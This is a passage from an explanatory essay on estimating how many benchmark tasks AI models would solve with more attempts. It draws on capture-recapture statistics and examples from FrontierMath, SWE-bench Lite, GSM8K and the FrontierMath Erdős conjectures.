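The narrow range depends on knowing the expected counts almost perfectly. In a real evaluation of 127 problems with 64 attempts each, the hard problem would go unsolved in all 64 attempts 92% of the time, and the evaluator would learn little about it. In a benchmark of problems like these, only about one task in 40,000 would be a hard one with exactly two solves. The ranges in the table therefore show the most an evaluator could learn from a given design.

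The width of the range depends on the easy tasks as well as the hard ones. Singh and Singh made up a benchmark with nine hard tasks and 119 easy ones, and varied only the easy tasks' success probabilities. When these were spread from 0.2 to 0.825, the top of the range from 16 attempts was 27 times the bottom. When they lay between 0.45 and 0.6, the top was about twice the bottom. Roughly speaking, a tight cluster of easy tasks takes fewer moments to describe, which leaves more moments to describe the hard tasks.

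The calculation is manageable because, when the number of attempts n is even, the two ends of the range come from distributions with only n/2 + 1 different values. The distribution with the highest failure share includes impossible tasks (p = 0), and the one with the lowest includes tasks that the set-up always solves (p = 1). Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was enough for 16 attempts but failed in all four cases with 32. For 64 attempts, Singh and Singh used 120 digits.

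### Errors of the beta forecast in both directions

The same records show how far a beta-binomial forecast can be from the truth, even without sampling noise. For this comparison, Singh and Singh added half a success and half a failure to each task's record, a common way to avoid estimates of exactly zero. They then fitted the beta distribution to the resulting counts for 64 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Failure share at 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta forecast |
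|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |

Three of the forecasts are too high. For the smaller model on MATH, the forecast coverage is off by only about two percentage points, but the forecast number of unsolved tasks is a third too large. The GSM8K forecast is too low by a factor of at least 85, measured from the bottom of the interval, and by a factor of about 210 measured from the middle. The beta distribution has to fit 126 fairly easy problems, so it gives almost no probability to a very hard one.

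The result for CodeContests also depends on the success probability the analyst assigns to the 87 of its 140 problems that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts each. If that probability is zero, the failure share at 1,000 attempts is 71.3%. Adding half a success instead gives each of these problems a probability of about 1 in 20,000 and lowers the failure share to 67.8%. The beta forecast of 72.3% is close to the first figure but clearly too high compared with the second. Ten thousand failures are consistent with both probabilities, so this comparison can't show how good the forecast was.

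### The range for the invented benchmark

The observed counts from 100 tasks rarely match the expected counts of any difficulty distribution exactly. To separate the effect of missing moments from sampling noise, suppose the true expected counts are those of the plain beta fit from the earlier forecasts. Many other distributions have the same first ten moments as that fit.

| Attempts per task | Fewest tasks unsolved | Plain beta fit | Most tasks unsolved |
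|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 19.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.1 |

At 20 attempts, the choice of distribution hardly affects the estimate, and sampling error is the main concern. At 1,000 attempts, the counts are consistent with anywhere from almost no unsolved tasks to 19. The low end comes from a distribution in which about 31% of the tasks have a success probability of 1.3% and none are harder. The high end comes from one in which 19% of the tasks are impossible and the hardest solvable ones have a success probability of 7%.

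The earlier beta model with a zero share of 20% predicted 20.9 unsolved tasks at 1,000 attempts, slightly above this range. Its expected counts differ a little from those of the plain fit, but 100 tasks are too few to tell the two sets of counts apart. A range that allowed for sampling error would be wider.

### A guarantee that needs only the unsolved share

Singh and Singh give a simple interval that does allow for sampling error and assumes no shape for the difficulty distribution. Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that a task is still unsolved after n attempts. The chance that it is unsolved after k attempts is then X^(k/n). For k above n, this is never larger than X, so R(k) cannot exceed R(n). By Jensen's inequality, the average of X^(k/n) over the tasks is at least the average of X, raised to the same power. Together, these give

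R(n)^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ R(n).

The analyst can calculate a confidence interval [a, b] for R(n) from the number of unsolved tasks. R(k) then lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least the same confidence.

In the invented data, 30 of the 100 tasks are unsolved after ten attempts. The standard exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) for the failure share is 0.212 to 0.400. The guaranteed range for the failure share is then 0.045 to 0.40 at 20 attempts and 0.0000002 to 0.40 at 100 attempts.

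The interval is wide because it uses only the number of unsolved tasks. Its lower end is possible only if all tasks are equally hard, and the other counts rule this out. If every task had an 11% chance of success on each attempt, which leaves 30% unsolved after ten, the set-up would almost never solve a task on all ten attempts, but it did so on ten tasks. The upper end applies to a wider population of similar tasks. For these 100 tasks, further attempts cannot leave more than 30 unsolved.

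Using all the solve counts and their sampling errors together would give a narrower interval. Singh and Singh describe how to construct one but have not implemented it.

### When an analyst can say more

The theorem concerns pooled counts from tasks drawn at random. If the 100 tasks are the whole population and the analyst keeps a separate record for each, every list of success probabilities implies a different distribution of results. Singh and Singh acknowledge this, but it helps little in practice with only ten attempts per task. A task with a 26% success probability fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures leave most values from 0% to 26% plausible.

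Separate records do help by letting the analyst use what is known about each task. Link recommends using measured characteristics of the animals to explain differences in catchability. An evaluator could do the same with, for example, a task's length or the number of files a software fix has to change.

Some pooled counts do determine the whole curve. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each tossed twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, half once and a quarter never, every coin must be fair, because any variation between coins would produce more double heads and double tails. Likewise, if a set-up attempted each of a very large set of tasks twice and its successes fell in the same proportions, every task would have a success probability of one half, and coverage at any budget could be calculated from those two attempts per task. Tasks in real benchmarks are seldom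 this uniform.

Another reason to trust forecasts based on a particular family is that they have correctly predicted results the analyst had not yet seen. When tested against 10,000 attempts per task, Kazdan and colleagues' beta-binomial forecasts did better than the alternatives they tried, and Singh and Singh say their theorem is not a reason to reject such forecasts. A good record on similar benchmarks is a reason to believe the assumed shape, although it comes from outside the counts at hand. Evaluators can check their forecasts more easily than biologists can, because they can make thousands of attempts at a task, while nobody can easily check how many hares a valley has.

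*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) is stricter and argues that analysts should publish no estimate if they cannot find an appropriate assumption to support it. This seems too strict for a benchmark, because the number of tasks already limits the answer and a range can still be useful. For example, at 100 attempts, even the low end of the range for the invented data would leave eight tasks unsolved.

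Another response is to estimate only part of the total. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes counting only the individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, because estimates of the total can have unlimited error when many individuals are almost impossible to catch. Counting only the tasks a model would solve within a stated number of attempts has a similar effect, but the cutoff is more gradual.

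### What to report

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators separate direct estimates, ranges that follow from the counts, and forecasts that depend on a model. A report on the invented benchmark could look like this.

| Kind of result | Attempts per task | Assumption about difficulty | Tasks unsolved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 10 | None | 30 |
| Identified range | 100 | None, but takes the beta fit's expected counts as exact | 8.2 to 19.1 |
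| Distribution-free 95% interval | 100 | None | 0.00002 to 40 |
| Model-based forecast | 100 | Beta, no impossible tasks | 14.2 |
| Model-based forecast | 100 | Beta, 20% of tasks impossible | 23.5 |

The report should also state the exact target and how the team allocated its attempts. If the team gave extra attempts to tasks that had failed, these ranges do not apply without further work. Beside each forecast, the report should give the method's record on withheld attempts, including the largest budget at which anyone has tested it. It should label fitted tail exponents the same way as other model-based results.

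Publishing the solve counts from Q0 to Qn would let readers who doubt the chosen model fit their own. If the team can also carry out the earlier plan of up to 2,700 further attempts at the 30 unsolved tasks, it can replace the range at 100 attempts with a direct estimate.

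## Comparing the estimate with what other set-ups solve

Even a direct count after 100 attempts per task applies only to the set-up used for those attempts. Readers who see "30 tasks unsolved" usually want to know what the model can do, but another team might solve many of the 30 on the first try by giving the same model different tools.

### Failures that repeat

A team's attempts all use the same model, prompt, tools and limit on time or text. If a task needs something that the set-up lacks, every attempt fails for the same reason. More attempts with that set-up don't help, just as more nights of trapping in a wildlife survey don't catch a hare that is too big for the trap door.

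Epoch AI gives models the same instructions in every attempt at one of its benchmarks. It recommends starting with a high-level plan and sets a hard limit that covers both the text a model reads and the text it writes.

Such limits can affect how many problems a model solves. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 solved 25% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath (all but the hardest tier) and ran over the limit on 3% of them. When Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, the model solved 29% and never ran over. The first score comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the difference.

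### Right about the set-up, wrong about the model

In this invented benchmark of 100 tasks, one model works under two set-ups that differ only in whether it has a web search tool. Fifteen of the tasks depend on facts the model doesn't know.

| Number of tasks | Success probability without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A team without the search tool makes ten attempts at each task. On average, 27.0 tasks remain unsolved, and the team solves 7.7 tasks exactly once and 3.9 exactly twice. From these counts, Chao's formula estimates that the set-up could still solve 7.0 of the unsolved tasks. This is correct, because 20 tasks have a 10% chance of success per attempt, and 35% of them stay unsolved after ten attempts. The formula is exact here because those 20 tasks are equally hard. The team concludes that its set-up cannot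 solve the other 20 unsolved tasks, and a thousand more attempts per task would confirm this.

With a search tool, the same model would solve 15 of those 20 tasks in half of its attempts. The first team could not learn this from its counts, because the 15 tasks add only to the number with no solves, just as the five impossible ones do.

### Teams as the capture occasions

To learn about the model instead of one set-up, an evaluator can treat each team as a capture occasion. Each row of the table then shows which teams solved that row's task.

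Suppose half of all teams provide a search tool, and five teams picked at random each make ten attempts per task. On average, they leave 5.6 tasks unsolved. One team without search would leave 20.1 unsolved after 50 attempts per task. In the five-team table, 3.3 tasks are solved by exactly one team and 8.3 by exactly two. Chao's formula gives 0.5 hidden tasks, close to the true 0.6.

| | Repeated attempts by one team | Results from several teams |
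|---|---|---|
| One occasion | One attempt at every task | One team's result on every task |
| What the estimate covers | Further tasks that this set-up would solve | Further tasks that more teams of the same kind would solve |
| Main assumption | Attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed | Teams are independent draws from a stated group of set-ups |

The assumption for several teams is much harder to satisfy because teams copy one another's tools and prompts, so ten teams may amount to two or three different approaches. If none of the five teams had a search tool, they would all fail on the same 15 tasks, and their estimate would be as wrong about the model as the single team's. A team that has read another's published solution also doesn't count as an independent occasion.

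Teams also differ in strength. If an analyst picks them at random from a large group, these differences make the estimate noisier but don't change the expected counts for a randomly chosen team. If the analyst has a fixed list of strong and weak teams, the chance of a solve varies by occasion as well as by task, so the analyst needs to combine the models Mt and Mh. If the teams all use the same grader and its answer key is wrong, it will reject correct answers from every team.

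### Ten runs or ten agents

In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite. They ran each of three open-source coding agents (Agentless, Aider and Moatless) ten times with the same settings. They also collected one set of answers from each of ten different agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Ten sets of answers from | Average solved by one set | Solved by at least one | Solved by all ten |
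|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 54.3% | 4.7% |
| Agentless, ten runs | 20.4% | 34.7% | 9.0% |
| Aider, ten runs | 21.7% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Moatless, ten runs | 15.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

The first two of the different agents together solved 36.3% of the issues, more than either Agentless or Moatless solved in ten runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who can generate only a few candidate answers should take them from different agents.

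The different agents had an advantage in this comparison, however, because they were better on average. A crude correction is to multiply each single agent's total by the ratio of the averages, which gives 45% for Agentless, 47% for Aider and 59% for Moatless. If anything, this overstates what repeated runs would solve, because multiplying a task's success probability by some factor raises its chance of being solved at least once by no more than that factor. Variety therefore seems to have helped compared with repeating Agentless or Aider, but the result for Moatless is inconclusive. The ten agents also used different language models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tools and prompts from that of the model.

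A smaller comparison keeps the model fixed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in the web app and six in another set-up, for a total of eight different problems. Each set-up solved two problems that the other missed. This is weak evidence that each can solve problems the other can't, since two runs of the same set-up also solve partly different problems. In Epoch AI's tests of GPT-5 on the easier tiers, a second run under one set-up increased the number of solved problems by about a fifth. On Tier 4, adding the second set-up increased it by a third, but from only six problems.

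### Changing the sampling rule or the training

A model can also solve new tasks when only its sampling method changes. In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, Helcig and Jaggi (2026) used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their method runs ten attempts in parallel and lowers a token's score in one attempt if other attempts have already put that token in the same position, which makes the answers differ more.

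Ordinary independent sampling failed to solve 61 of 600 GSM8K problems in two batches of ten attempts. Ten attempts under the new rule solved an average of 54.1% of those 61.

A small part of this gain comes from how the 61 problems were selected, because a few of them would also have been solved with more ordinary attempts. Ordinary coverage rose from 89.8% at 20 attempts to 90.9% at 32, an increase of about six problems, or a tenth of the 61. At 50 ordinary attempts it was still only 91.7% of all the problems, compared with 93.3% for ten attempts under the new rule. An accurate forecast of the ordinary curve would therefore still have been a poor guide to what the model could solve.

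Single-attempt scores did not show this. The average attempt was right slightly less often under the new rule (70.8%, compared with 72.3%). The new rule raised success rates on the problems that ordinary sampling never solved, but lowered them on some that it always solved.

Attempts that influence one another break the independence assumption, so part of the gain could come from the coupling. Helcig and Jaggi calculate that coupling could account for at most about 1.9 of the 5.9 percentage points of coverage gained, so at least two thirds must come from changed success rates on individual problems. The benefit also depends on the benchmark. On MATH, the new rule solved only 17% of the problems that ordinary sampling had never solved.

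Training can also raise or lower success rates. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, across several model families and benchmarks. It concludes that the base models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained models. On some problems, only the base model had a path to the right answer.

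A claim about "all" cases is hard to establish from finite samples, and a path that never appears in a trained model's attempts may only have become rare. Suppose training lowers the success probability on a task from 1% to 0.01%. In 1,000 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the task at least once, while the trained model has about a 10% chance of doing so. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would probably list the task as unsolved, so a claim about what "the model" can do needs to specify the base or the trained version.

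### A ceiling for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, the source of the 70% ceiling mentioned earlier, comes closest to a real test of these estimates. It covered the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath and began with 32 runs of GPT-5 under one set-up.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
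| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

With each doubling of the number of runs, the gain shrank by about one percentage point. Continuing this pattern would add about 0.5 points at 64 runs and nothing after that, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. This extrapolation is rough, and Epoch AI concedes that the curve might instead keep rising very slowly without limit.

If the ceiling were 50%, GPT-5 could solve at most 11 more problems. Epoch AI's other runs had already solved 31 problems that these 32 GPT-5 runs missed. The other runs fall into five groups, which differ in model, tools and number of attempts.

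| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems that no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Together the groups solved 165 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems in 16 runs that no other group solved, while GPT-5 found one in 32 runs. Epoch AI thinks ChatGPT Agent solved those 14 because it had web search, which no other system had.

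Twenty-five problems were solved in exactly one of the six groups. If each group counts as one sampling occasion, then by the Good-Turing method one more group of the same kind should add 25/6, or about four, newly solved problems. This is only a rough guide, because the six groups are far from a random sample and range in size from one run to 52.

Epoch AI added about seven percentage points for unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another six for all the other models, which brought its overall ceiling to 70%. The six points were a guess, not an estimate from a curve. Adding the gains assumes that no two models would solve the same new problem, which raises the ceiling. But the sum doesn't account for tools that none of the groups had.

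The groups also used the same answer keys. At least two groups solved 140 of the 165 problems, and Epoch AI took this large overlap as a sign that the models had similar skills. Wrong keys would also produce some of this overlap, and the 2026 audit found far more errors than Epoch AI had allowed for.

A later model's high score on the corrected problems would not show that the 2025 ceiling was wrong for GPT-5, because the model and the grader have both changed. The list of problems has also changed slightly, and according to systems-analysis.ru, Tiers 1–3 now have 285 private problems instead of 290, plus ten public ones. A fair test would regrade GPT-5's 32 runs wherever only the answer key changed and repeat them wherever the problem itself changed.

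Results from later models can show something different, which is whether a new model is more reliable or has new abilities, a question Epoch AI raised in 2025. If its gains come from the 165 problems that some earlier run had solved, it has mainly become more reliable. If many come from the other 125, it can do things that the earlier systems could not, except where an earlier failure was due to a wrong answer key.

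### Open problems with a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in the formal language Lean. The benchmark separates an official result from everything else that people have tried. In the official runs, a model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

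A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different agent configuration. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
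| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the solutions to the three additional conjectures cost more than $300. If every attempt had stopped at $300, two conjectures would have been solved every time and 66 never. With no conjecture solved exactly once, the Good-Turing rate and the jackknife estimate would both be zero. Zero might have been accurate for the $300 set-up, but the same model could solve at least three more conjectures with more money. However, a model may pace its work by the budget it is shown, so an attempt with a lower limit might have finished sooner.

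The official run shows how directly the count depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated Astra's spending at another model's rates, which were about half as high. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the official score once they knew the real prices.

Astra failed all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, with two to five attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, one more attempt at each of the 56 would solve at most 1.5 conjectures on average, with 95% confidence. A higher average would have made 172 failures less than 5% likely.

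Other people and systems soon solved far more than that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, compared with Astra's five. The list counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and OpenAI published many of them that month in a large release of proofs. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the proofs came from an unreleased model, which OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

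The 12 further solutions came from a different model and a different prompt, so they don't contradict the estimate of 1.5, which applied only to more attempts by Astra under similar conditions. The new prompt included an instruction to resolve a problem even if it was "open", as thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The release doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can replicate them. A Lean proof is valid however many attempts it took, but the success rate per attempt remains unknown.

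Some of Astra's failures may have come from having to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model that found such an argument could reach its spending limit on every attempt before it finished writing the proof in Lean. Teams that accept ordinary written proofs avoid this problem, but they need experts to check the proofs.

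Comparisons on these conjectures will become harder as solutions spread, because later models may have been trained on them. As of October 2026, no model Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, when all 68 were still unsolved. To include newer models, evaluators can leave out the conjectures solved before those models' cutoffs and compare all models on the rest.
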